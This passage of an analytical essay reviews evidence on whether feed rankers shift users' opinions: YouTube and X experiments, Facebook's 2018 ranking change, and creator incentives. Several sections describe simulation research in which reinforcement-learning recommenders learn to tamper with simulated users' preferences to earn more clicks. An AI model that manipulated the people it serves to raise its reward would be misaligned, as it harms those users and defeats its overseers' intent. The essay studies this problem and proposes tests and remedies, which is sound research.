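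Experiments with YouTube's recommendations have found very little effect on what people think. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues, including Guess (2025), ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 people on a website they built to look like YouTube. The site showed real videos about gun control or the minimum wage and based its recommendations on YouTube's own.

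In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. A balanced recommender offered two videos on the same side as the last one and two on the other side, while a slanted recommender offered three on the same side and one on the other. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side.

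Slanted recommendations influenced what people watched. Compared with balanced ones, they made conservatives' choices 12 percentage points less liberal and liberals' choices 6 points more liberal. But policy opinions changed detectably in only two groups, both in the third experiment. On a scale from 0 to 1, conservatives became 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video became 0.05 more conservative. Trust in the media and affective polarization hardly changed.

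The treatment was weaker than it may sound. Each participant chose at most four videos, so a shift of 12 points replaces about half a video with one from the other side, and a shift of 6 points replaces about a quarter of a video. Changes that small are unlikely to persuade people much. Liu and colleagues reply that sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, while half of the comparable persuasion experiments they reviewed showed people their material for 101 seconds or less. Some of those experiments found strong effects. The opening video also moved moderates' opinions a little when slanted recommendations followed it, which suggests that the surveys could detect persuasion.

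The fourth experiment, in 2024, tested the rabbit hole more directly. Participants had to watch a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase made no detectable difference to their opinions, though moderates responded slightly to whether the series was liberal or conservative.

This counts against the idea that YouTube's recommendations quickly radicalize ordinary viewers. It is weaker evidence about a system that learns what each person responds to, because the recommendations did not adapt to anyone's viewing history. The experiments also covered only two well-known issues, and many people had probably already made up their minds about them. Liu and colleagues accept that years of exposure might have effects that half an hour does not.

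### What short experiments on individuals miss

All of these studies compare averages, and an average can hide a large change in a few people. If one user in a hundred became 50 degrees colder towards the other party and nobody else changed, the average would fall by half a degree. Piccardi and colleagues planned their experiments to detect changes of 2 to 2.5 degrees, so they would almost certainly have missed this drop. This is a serious gap because the people who watch extreme videos are a small and unusual group.

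A longer experiment on individuals would still miss anything that affects both groups equally. If ranked feeds make a false story about a politician popular and newspapers then cover it, people on the chronological feed read that coverage too. The story's effect disappears when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's, even if it changed everybody's vote. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's collection of comments that journalists and politicians use X heavily and carry what they see there into other media, so its ranking may influence people who have never opened the app.

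People who post also respond to what a feed rewards, so some would write different posts if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand readers leaves nearly every writer's incentives unchanged. Milli and colleagues criticized the Meta experiment for this reason, because its participants still read posts that people had written for a ranked platform.

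These gaps don't all imply that the true effects are larger. An effect that appears the day after a week of treatment might fade within a month, or people might get used to a feed and stop reacting to it. Piccardi and colleagues did not survey anyone later, so we don't know how long the two-degree change lasted.

### How large the effects are

Two degrees out of 100 is a small change. Piccardi and colleagues compare it with the slow rise in affective polarization in the United States, where their two results equal about 3 and 3.6 years of change. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar benchmark of 0.6 degrees a year and reports an average reduction of 1.5 degrees from five alternative rankers. The arithmetic is fair, but the comparison can mislead because the national trend is so slow that any measurable effect will equal several years of it.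 A shift measured the day after an experiment is also not the same as reversing a decades-long trend.

The effect on policy opinions in X's switch-on experiment is also modest. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. Most people's answers to any one question would stay the same, and no one would have to change party. Across a large platform, though, such shifts affect many people. If a million people like those in the experiment switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one, the estimates imply that about 55,000 more of them would consider the investigations into Trump unacceptable seven weeks later.

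## Can a ranker learn to change its users?

A ranker can learn to change its users if its training rewards it for clicks that come later. Researchers have demonstrated this with simulated users, but that doesn't show whether any real feed has learned to do it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the best-known version of this worry in *Human Compatible* (2019). He considers an algorithm that maximizes the probability that users click on the items it shows them. Russell argues that the algorithm gets more clicks by making people's preferences more predictable than by showing them what they already like, because it can then show them items they are likely to click. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm may push people towards extremes. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

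The algorithm gets more clicks from people who nearly always click on some kind of item that it can supply. Predictability alone is not enough, since somebody who ignores every post is also perfectly predictable. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate subcommittee, Russell appeals to common sense to support the link between extreme views and predictable clicking. D'Ignazi and colleagues' news experiment gives that link a little support, because participants with extreme views liked or shared more of the articles they clicked than other participants did.

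Russell's argument combines three claims that need different evidence:

- What people see changes what they later want.
- The training objective rewards a ranker for changing people.
- Deployed rankers have learned to change people for that reason.

The experiments on X support a modest version of the claim about exposure, since some opinions shifted slightly after people switched to the ranked feed. Theory and simulation can test the claim about the objective, but the companies hold most of the data needed to test the claim about deployed rankers.

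### Today's click and tomorrow's

In this invented example, a ranker shows a user one post a day for two days. Each day it can show either a calm guide to the town budget or a rant against the town council. On the first day, the user has a 30% chance of clicking the guide and a 20% chance of clicking the rant. Seeing the rant makes the user angrier with the council, which raises the chance of clicking a rant on the second day to 50%. Seeing the guide leaves both chances the same.

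| Shown today | Chance of a click today | Best chance tomorrow | Expected clicks over two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide | 30% | 30% | 0.6 |
| Rant | 20% | 50% | 0.7 |

A ranker that counts only the next click shows the guide on both days. A ranker that counts both clicks shows the rant twice. If $c$ is the loss in expected clicks today, $g$ is the gain tomorrow and $\gamma$ is the weight the ranker gives to tomorrow, it shows the rant whenever

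$$\gamma g > c$$

Here $g$ is 0.2 and $c$ is 0.1, so the ranker scores higher by showing the rant if tomorrow counts for more than half as much as today. A much smaller change can be enough if it lasts. If the user's new taste lasted 30 days and every day counted equally, a gain of about a third of a percentage point a day would make up for the ten points lost at the start.

Researchers call a ranker short-sighted, or myopic, if it counts only the immediate reward. The usual way to train one that looks further ahead is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and learns which bring the most reward over time. Looking ahead isn't bad in itself. A short-sighted system might send so many notifications that people switch them off, while one that looks further ahead would learn to send fewer.

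X's published formula mostly ignores long-term effects, because it adds up predicted reactions to a single post. But it gives following an author eight times the weight of a like, and most of the engagement from a follow comes later. The formula therefore rewards one lasting change, which is to the list of accounts a user follows, even if the ranker doesn't plan ahead.

A short-sighted ranker can also accidentally change what people want. Suppose the user's initial chance of clicking the rant is 35%. Both rankers now show it, and the user gets just as angry with either one. Someone looking at the feed couldn't tell which ranker produced it.

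*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a definition that separates the two cases. A ranker exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have taught it to make in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences. The far-sighted ranker was tampering when it showed the 20% rant, because without that effect it would have shown the guide. Showing the 35% rant wasn't tampering, since it would have done so in either world.

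### A learner that showed people the other side first

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard reinforcement learner would learn to tamper with its users. They trained it on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. It made 30 recommendations in a row to one user at a time, each an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side gradually raised users' chance of clicking articles from their own side, to a maximum of 75%. The researchers simplified this effect from studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization.

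With left-wing users, the learner mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles in the first quarter of the session, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked them. By the second half the users had become keener on left-wing articles, and the learner showed them those. It did the reverse with right-wing users. For the simulated centrist, the recommendations closely matched the user's initial tastes, because opposing articles had no useful effect on that user. This difference is good evidence that the learner was using the effect of opposing articles and not just pushing everyone in one direction.

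A rough calculation shows why the detour can increase total clicks. If the ranker shows the strongly left-wing user right-wing articles for a quarter of the session, it loses about 2.25 clicks, because the user has a 10% chance of clicking each of those 7.5 recommendations instead of a 40% chance. The remaining 15 recommendations make up for that loss if the user's chance of clicking left-wing articles rises from 40% to 55%.

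However, a much cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training runs kept producing the tampering strategy even though another policy did about as well. The similar rewards also suggest that deliberate tampering gained little in this simulation. They don't show that a harmless policy can do as well, though, since about a third of the random recommendations would have come from the opposing side and polarized users too.

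### Picking the best version can bring the incentive back

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that rewarding a ranker only for the next click can fail to stop it from learning to change its users, even when nobody changes the reward. The low-bandwidth oracle relies on the same idea when it limits the reward to one episode. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that a system causes in its own future inputs, such as a news ranker changing its readers. They call an incentive to cause such changes hidden if acting on it would improve performance but the system doesn't learn to do so.

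One of their tests is a repeated game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. But a short-sighted learner should defect, because it counts only the current reward and the benefit of cooperating comes a round later. Cooperation is therefore a bad sign in this test, since it means the learner is sacrificing present reward for future reward.

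Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and varies their settings. Each learner still learned only from its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored higher and the procedure copied them. Cooperation became common, especially in large populations with frequent replacement.

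The incentive also returned without copying. A short-sighted version of Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with no population. The algorithm usually repeated its previous move, so cooperation tended to coincide with high rewards, and it failed to learn that defecting was better in the short run.

Companies also choose among rankers by running A/B tests, where they give two versions to separate groups of users and compare the results. In an endnote to *Human Compatible*, Russell says that a simple algorithm trained on past examples may not change users' preferences unless a company uses A/B tests to choose among versions of it.

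The town budget example shows how this could happen. Version 1 always shows the guide. Version 2 has a fault that makes it overrate rants, so it always shows the rant. After one day, version 1 leads 0.3 clicks per user to 0.2. After two days, version 2 leads 0.7 to 0.6, and the company keeps it without needing to know why it won. Neither version ranked items by their effect on the next day's clicks, but the company's comparison included those clicks.

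Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which rotates the learners among copies of the environment so that none of them benefits from changes it made. In the example, the two groups of users would trade versions overnight. Version 1 would then show the guide to users who had already seen a rant, and finish with 0.6. Version 2, the faulty one, would show the rant to users who hadn't, and lose with 0.4. An A/B test that keeps each user in the same group for weeks lets each version benefit from the changes it made to its users.

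Context swapping mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the researchers' simulated news site. The site's ranker chose which type of article to put at the top and predicted what each user would click. Seeing an article raised users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The ranker could therefore improve its accuracy by predicting better, by changing users' interests or by driving away users who were hard to predict. Russell's account leaves out the last possibility.

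Population-based training with 20 learners made the rankers accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests faster and by a larger amount. The extra change appeared only in rankers with an accuracy above 60%. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. So a weak ranker may not learn to exploit an incentive to change its users, even if a more accurate one would.

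A real A/B test selects much more coarsely than population-based training. Choosing between two versions provides at most one bit of selection, and engineers have to build both versions first. One test is very unlikely to produce a strategy as elaborate as the three-stage one that Kasirzadeh and Evans found. But hundreds of tests in a row could still favour small changes that make users easier to engage, provided the effects show up before each test ends.

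### Putting a price on changed preferences

Before launching a new ranker, a company could also estimate how it would change users and penalize the ranker for unwanted changes. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) developed a way to do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. An induced preference shift is a change the recommender causes in what a user wants. Their method trains a model on records of what users saw and chose, then uses it to simulate how the same users' preferences would develop under a different ranker.

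The harder part is deciding which changes are bad, because people's tastes change anyway. Carroll and colleagues use two reference points. One is what the user wanted at the start. The other is what the user would have come to want after seeing random recommendations, which they call natural preference shifts. Their penalized ranker maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \left( x_t \cdot u_t + x_t \cdot u_0 + x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{random}} \right)$$

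Here $x_t$ describes the item the user chooses at step $t$, and $u_t$ describes the user's preferences then. Their product is the item's value to the user. The other two terms value the same item by the user's initial preferences, $u_0$, and by the preferences the user would have had under random recommendations. A ranker that turned a keen gardener into a conspiracy theorist could score well on the first term but would score badly on the other two.

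The researchers tested this on simulated users who all started with similar preferences. They designed these users to choose less randomly when their preferences were in some regions of the space of possible preferences, so a ranker could get more engagement by shifting users' preferences there. The table gives average totals over a run.

| Ranker | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
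|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted ranker got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one. But the items it led users to choose had negative value when judged by either their initial or their natural preferences. The short-sighted ranker moved users in the same direction, but less far. The penalty kept the far-sighted ranker's users much closer to both sets of preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by 30%, which few companies would consider a small loss.

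A real company would also lack the true preferences that the simulation provides. When the researchers used their learned model of users to estimate the unpenalized far-sighted ranker's value by natural preferences, they got 2.05, but the true figure was −1.09. The model missed most of the damage but still rated the penalized ranker well above the unpenalized one, so it may be more useful for comparing rankers than for deciding whether one is safe.

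The penalty can also discourage good changes. Someone who discovers opera through a recommendation has moved away from their initial tastes, and perhaps from the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalize harmless rankers.

### What simulated users leave open

The evidence that rankers can learn to change people comes from simulated users, and each team wrote its own rules for how exposure changes those users. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, seeing a topic makes people more interested in it. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, seeing the other side's articles makes people keener on their own side. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users drift towards preferences they expect the feed to satisfy. A ranker trying to make somebody more left-wing would therefore show left-wing articles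 in Krueger and colleagues' simulation and right-wing ones in Kasirzadeh and Evans's.

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their simulated users to change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and that nobody had yet measured how much such unwanted influence happens in practice. The simulations are strong evidence that ordinary training methods can teach a ranker to change its users when doing so is rewarded, but they can't establish whether changing real people is rewarded enough for a ranker to learn it.

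Some newer simulations use language models to play the users. In *SimUSER* (2025), a recommender offered 50 such users only action and horror films, and the researchers asked them to rate 500 randomly chosen films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of recommendations. The simulated users tended to rate the overrepresented genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages, and to rate very different genres lower. The researchers didn't have to program this effect with an equation, which is an improvement. But the language model may be repeating patterns in its training data about how people react to familiar things. The recommender also followed a fixed rule, so the study tests how exposure affects ratings, not whether a ranker would learn to exploit that effect.

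*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) explains why the gap is hard to close. Platform policies and short observation periods limit experiments with real users, while simulations depend on assumptions that may not hold outside them. The 2023 experiment on X studied real users for seven weeks. It measured how the ranking affected their opinions, but not whether X's ranker had learned to produce that effect.

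### The sceptics' case

Sceptics expressed doubts in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a thread that zdgroff started on the Effective Altruism Forum. Zdgroff accepted that a sophisticated enough system would do what Russell described but doubted that existing ones could. Changing people is hard, so any gain from it would probably be indistinguishable from noise, or tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like.

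Zdgroff's objection about noise seems stronger against a ranker learning a long-term plan than against a company selecting among versions of a ranker. Suppose users click 5% of the posts they see, and a new version raises this to 5.1% by changing their tastes. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, the company would need about 760,000 independent views in each group to detect the difference reliably. A large platform can collect that many very quickly, so noise wouldn't stop an A/B test from favouring the new version. Learning a long-term plan is much harder, because the ranker has to work out which of last month's hundreds of posts led to today's click.

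Zdgroff also distinguished changing what people want from telling them about something new. Someone who discovers a YouTube channel may click on its next ten videos without their taste changing. Another commenter, Ozzie Gooen, thought the line between information and preference was thin, and gave the example of political disagreement about abortion.

A commenter called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so a ranker that maximizes clicks shows it to them, and the content may then make them more extreme. Russell's account and this one can predict the same feed. When someone objected that it doesn't matter whether a model radicalizes people "intentionally", reallyeli instead asked whether training would still have picked the same model if extreme content did not make people more predictable. Reallyeli guessed that it would, because extreme content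 also gets clicks in the short term. The question is very close to Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of tampering, and the 35% rant is an example of tampering.

The thread produced little evidence. Gooen mentioned people who had become more extreme after watching or reading the news, which would show at most that media can change people. In the most relevant reply, a commenter pointed out that Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications. Depending on what information that system used, it could have had an incentive to change users' preferences. But the commenter couldn't tell from Facebook's paper whether a short-sighted method would have worked just as well.

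Later evidence gives little support to Russell's prediction about extremes. Using bots, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that YouTube's recommendations steered far-right viewers towards more moderate videos, the opposite of what the prediction suggests. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) call the evidence for those three ideas mixed and complain that almost every paper defines them differently. In the 2023 testimony, Russell based the claim on theoretical analysis and simulations. He told the senators that company secrecy prevented the large-scale experiments needed to test it, and asked for laws giving researchers access.

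Those who worry about feeds can reply that harm doesn't require a learned strategy. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking showed people more hostile political posts than they wanted, and a ranker that optimizes only for the next reply can do that. It makes little difference to the reader whether the effect came from a learned strategy.

Which explanation is right matters to anyone trying to fix the feed. Training a ranker to consider only immediate clicks could remove its incentive to change users, but it wouldn't stop the ranker from showing rants that people click on today. A more capable ranker that plans better would probably make the effect worse if it has learned to change people to get more clicks later, but needn't if the change is only a side effect of predicting clicks.

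### Data that would settle the dispute

To test whether changing users increases their total clicks, a platform could occasionally replace a top-ranked post with a particular kind of lower-ranked one for randomly chosen users. It would then compare their clicks with everyone else's over the next few months, which would give measured values for $c$ and $g$. If no kind of post led to enough later clicks to make up for the initial loss, the strategy Russell describes would not increase the ranker's total clicks.

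To find out whether a ranker has learned to tamper, the company could train a second version on altered records. These would replace each user's later clicks with a prediction of what the user would have clicked if earlier recommendations had not affected their tastes. If the two rankers order posts in the same way, the original isn't tampering. If the original gives up immediate clicks to show posts that the second one ranks low, it probably is tampering. The predictions would have to be accurate, and Carroll and colleagues' learned model shows how far off such predictions can be.

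Reallyeli suggested a more direct test, in which the ranker chooses between two posts. One is likely to get a click. The other is less likely to, but it polarizes the people who click on it. A short-sighted ranker should choose the first, so if it consistently chose the second, that would be hard to explain without a learned strategy.

For A/B tests, companies could adapt an experiment that zdgroff proposed. When a test ends, they would give both groups the same ranker and keep recording what people click. If users of the winning version still clicked more than the other group, or on a narrower range of posts, part of that version's win came from lasting changes in its users. As zdgroff conceded, this wouldn't separate new preferences from new information, such as learning that a channel exists. Companies could partly address this by telling both groups about the same channels and asking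 them what they want to see.

Outsiders can already run X's published ranker on posts they choose, which is enough for a rough version of reallyeli's test. They would still need X's records to know which posts change people and for how long.

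## Does the pool of items stay the same once it is ranked?

On a feed, the pool changes because people can see which posts do well, and some then write more like them. The arguments for the safety of selection mostly assume that the pool stays the same. A low-bandwidth oracle picks from a list that people set beforehand, and a quantilizer's guarantee is relative to a fixed distribution of human behaviour.

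In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary published in November, Clementson (2026) argues that research on feeds has neglected whether ranking changes the pool of items. Most experiments test whether a ranked feed changes the person reading it. Clementson calls engagement ranking a selection environment, in which some messages are rewarded and people who post learn what spreads. The supply of posts available to everyone gradually changes, and it can get worse even if no experiment finds a shift in individual readers' opinions.

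An invented example shows how the usual methods could miss a change in the pool. Hostile posts make up 10% of a platform's pool, and the ranker shows them 1.5 times as often as a chronological feed would, so they fill 15% of the ranked feed. A few years later, writers have noticed what does well, and hostile posts make up 20% of the pool and 30% of the ranked feed. Auditors would find the same ratio of 1.5 and report no change. An experiment that moved readers from the ranked feed to the chronological one would measure the effect of going from 30% to 20% hostile posts, but not the effect of the doubling in both feeds.

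### Copying the winner

Imitation also weakens the best argument for selection-only systems, which is that a ranker can't show anything extreme until a person writes it. In the earlier invented feed, which ranked posts by quality plus twice their provocation, the top post out of 1,000 had an average value to readers of −1.45. Even with ten billion posts, it was only −2.88.

If the next day's 1,000 writers all start from that top post, and their posts vary around it as much as the first day's posts varied around the average, the second day's top post has an average value of −2.90. Two rounds of 1,000 posts, with copying in between, therefore go slightly further than a single search through ten billion posts. If the writers move only a tenth of the way towards each day's winner, the top post reaches −2.90 in eleven rounds.

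Real writers wouldn't keep this up indefinitely, because they have reputations to protect and readers who may leave. But the original pool no longer sets the limit.

### Facebook's 2018 change

The best-documented case began in January 2018, when Mosseri (2018), who ran Facebook's News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts that start conversations and put friends and family ahead of publishers. He warned that Pages whose posts people rarely reacted to or commented on would likely lose the most distribution, so publishers knew roughly what to aim for.

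Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen, lists the points for the first half of 2018. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, a reply to an event invitation earned 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. A comment of about five different words counted as significant. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A six-word insult between strangers therefore earned 9 points, while a like earned 0.3.

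Part of Facebook's plan was to change the pool, though it wanted more posts from ordinary users, not angrier ones from publishers. People had been posting and commenting less, and the company wanted to reverse that. It chose the weights partly by surveying more than 69,000 people about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also ran experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more their writers would post.

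In the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe how publishers responded to Facebook's ranking. In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of one of BuzzFeed's own posts, a list of things that almost all white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care struggled to reach readers. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

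BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of that year, so Peretti had a reason to complain. But Facebook's own researchers found something similar. A November 2018 memo reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that other popular publishers had the same problem.

Political parties told Facebook much the same. According to an internal Facebook report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but "you use what works". Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform. If that is true, the ranking affected the policies voters could choose from as well as the tone of the posts.

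A pool can also change without anybody learning anything, if some suppliers lose their audience and others gain one. The local news site Topix lost 53% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and its former chief executive said Facebook had been its main source of traffic. Poland's far-right Confederation party formed late that year and won 7% of the vote a year later. The head of its social media team gave Facebook about 70% of the credit, according to a Washington Post report in Stars and Stripes (2021).

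The same report gives reasons to doubt parts of this story. The analytics firm Sotrender examined the Polish parties' official pages and found that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But the opposition party Civic Platform had already become more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Official pages may not show the most negative content, because Law and Justice's attacks on LGBT "ideology" didn't run on its main account. Still, parties that tell Facebook its algorithm made them go negative are also excusing themselves.

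Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes an American study in which local Republican parties gained more engagement than Democratic ones, although the Democrats posted more. The researchers said they couldn't identify the cause without seeing the algorithm.

### Facebook's account and its corrections

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the change as a sacrifice because he expected people to spend less time on the site. Research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares. The company had tested MSI three times on some users before launch. Hagey and Horwitz also report that the change had a benefit, because users found posts from close connections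 more meaningful and those posts were more trustworthy.

In *What the Wall Street Journal got wrong*, Clegg (2021) replied for Facebook that the newspaper's series contained "deliberate mischaracterizations" and quoted leaked documents selectively. Clegg argued that a company can turn down a researcher's proposal without ignoring the research. Other spokespeople said that the world's divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed and that a ranking change did not cause them.

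That last defence is a response to a much bigger accusation than the one the parties made. A ranking change can lead a party to post more attacks without causing a country's divisions. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, nearly conceded the parties' smaller claim when he said of any optimization that "there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited".

Facebook's later corrections mostly changed what the formula rewarded. An angry reaction had earned 5 points, the same as the other emoji reactions. Facebook cut it to 1.5 points and then, in about October 2020, to zero. In the spring of 2020, Facebook also reduced "downstream MSI" for posts about civic matters and health. This part of the formula promoted a post if the system expected people further along a chain of reshares to comment on it or share it. In early tests, this reduction cut the spread of false posts.

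Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version but, according to an internal memo, wouldn't launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions (MSI). In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. By that October, the Confederation had noticed little effect from Facebook's changes. It had 664,000 followers, more than any other Polish party, and changing the weights doesn't remove existing followers.

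### A model of creators competing to be shown

The leaked documents can't separate the effect of the ranking from everything else that happened in 2018. A model can at least show whether sensible creators would respond as the parties described. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) presents a model in which each creator makes one item and chooses its quality, $q$, and its amount of gaming, $g$. Gaming means tricks that attract engagement but annoy readers, such as a sensational headline.

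In a simple version, each item has a quality $q$ and an amount of gaming $g$. Its engagement is $q + g$, and its value to the reader is $1 + q - g$. The platform shows the item with the highest engagement, but skips any item with a value below 0, because the reader would rather do something else. A creator gains 1 if their item is shown and loses $q$ for producing quality, but loses nothing for gaming.

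Suppose Ben writes a post of quality 0.6 and Carla writes one of quality 0.4, both without tricks. The platform shows Ben's post, the better one, and the reader gets a value of 1.6. Anyone who tested the ranker on this pool would conclude that engagement measures quality perfectly.

Then Carla adds 1.4 of gaming, which raises her post's engagement to 1.8 and lowers its value to 0, the minimum the platform will show. Ben adds 1.6, reaches 2.2 and wins again. The reader sees Ben's post in both cases, and its quality is the same, but it now has no value to the reader.

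Once both creators have used as many tricks as readers will tolerate, they can compete only on quality. In equilibrium, each picks a quality at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A quality of 0.4 then wins 40% of the time and costs 0.4, so a creator breaks even at any level and can't gain by choosing a different one. The table gives the average result for the item shown.

| Platform ranks by | Quality | Gaming | Engagement | Value to reader |
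|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random pick) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a feed picks posts at random, creators have no reason to put in effort or to use tricks. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all readers are alike and would get some value even from a post made with no effort, engagement ranking always leaves them worse off than random picks.

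Immorlica and colleagues also prove that the quality readers consume falls as gaming takes more effort, because tricks then use up effort that creators could have put into quality. In the example, if gaming takes half as much effort as quality, the average quality of the item shown drops from 0.67 to 0.14. They conclude that platforms may improve quality by publishing their formulas, as Twitter did, since creators would waste less effort working out what gets rewarded. But in this example the reader's average value rises slightly, from 0 to 0.08, when gaming takes effort, so higher quality doesn't necessarily leave readers better off.

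The result of the comparison with random picks also depends on readers being alike. If there are two kinds of reader, who differ in how much gaming they tolerate, engagement ranking can do better or worse than random picks. The model also assumes that readers know what a post is worth to them before they read it, so they never regret reading one. This assumption favors the platform.

Immorlica and colleagues used Milli and colleagues' survey of Twitter users to test one prediction, that higher-quality posts also contain more gaming. They measured quality by likes and gaming by the author's anger. Angrier tweets got more likes, but the correlation was weak, at 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are also a poor measure of quality, because people may like a tweet for its anger.

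### What feedback does to people who post

Better evidence comes from following the same people over time. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million tweets. Users whose expressions of outrage got positive feedback were more likely to express outrage again. Two experiments with 240 people in total had similar results, so the pattern is unlikely to be only a result of users and their followers getting angrier at the same time.

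Politicians also respond to feedback. Formentin (2025), in *Feedback dynamics in Politics*, fitted a simple model to more than 1.5 million tweets that members of the British, Spanish and Greek parliaments posted in 2021. Engagement with their tweets influenced the tone of later ones. Opposition members reacted more to engagement with negative tweets, and government members to engagement with positive ones. The same feedback can push two groups in different directions, which might explain why Poland's governing party became more positive while others complained of being forced to attack.

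What politicians learn depends on what their audience rewards. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts and found that people were more likely to share posts about the other political side than posts about their own. The increase in shares was 4.8 times as large as the increase from negative language. But *From Attention to Dialogue* (2026) found that Republican legislators were about 2% more likely to retweet Democrats again after their earlier retweets of Democrats gained more engagement. Feedback can evidently reward contact with opponents too. However, a retweet may be an attack, and Democrats' language became slightly more toxic as their cross-party posts gained attention.

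The rewards for hostility also have a limit. *The Politics Attention Makes* (2026) found that predicted engagement on X rises with a post's toxicity up to the sixth of ten toxicity bands, then falls. The most successful 1% of posts had a median toxicity score of 0.039, below the 0.065 for all posts. People who learn from this feedback would become a bit more antagonistic, but would have little reason to be as abusive as possible. The steady slide in the invented copying example would therefore stop well short of the worst posts people can write, at least on this measure.

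This evidence shows that posters respond to their audience, which is not quite the same as responding to a ranker, because people got likes on chronological feeds too. Kevin Munger, a political scientist, thinks audience feedback on producers is "by far the largest effect" of social media. A ranker adds to this effect by choosing which posts get an audience, but the research on individual posters doesn't measure how much it adds.

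Facebook's experiments with extra likes and comments came closest to a direct test, but they predicted how much people would post rather than what they would say. To isolate the ranker's effect, a platform could randomly split its writers into two groups and give predicted replies more weight when ranking one group's posts than the other's. After several months, it would compare what the two groups write. Readers would have to see posts from both groups, so that any difference came from the writers.

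### When AI writes the posts

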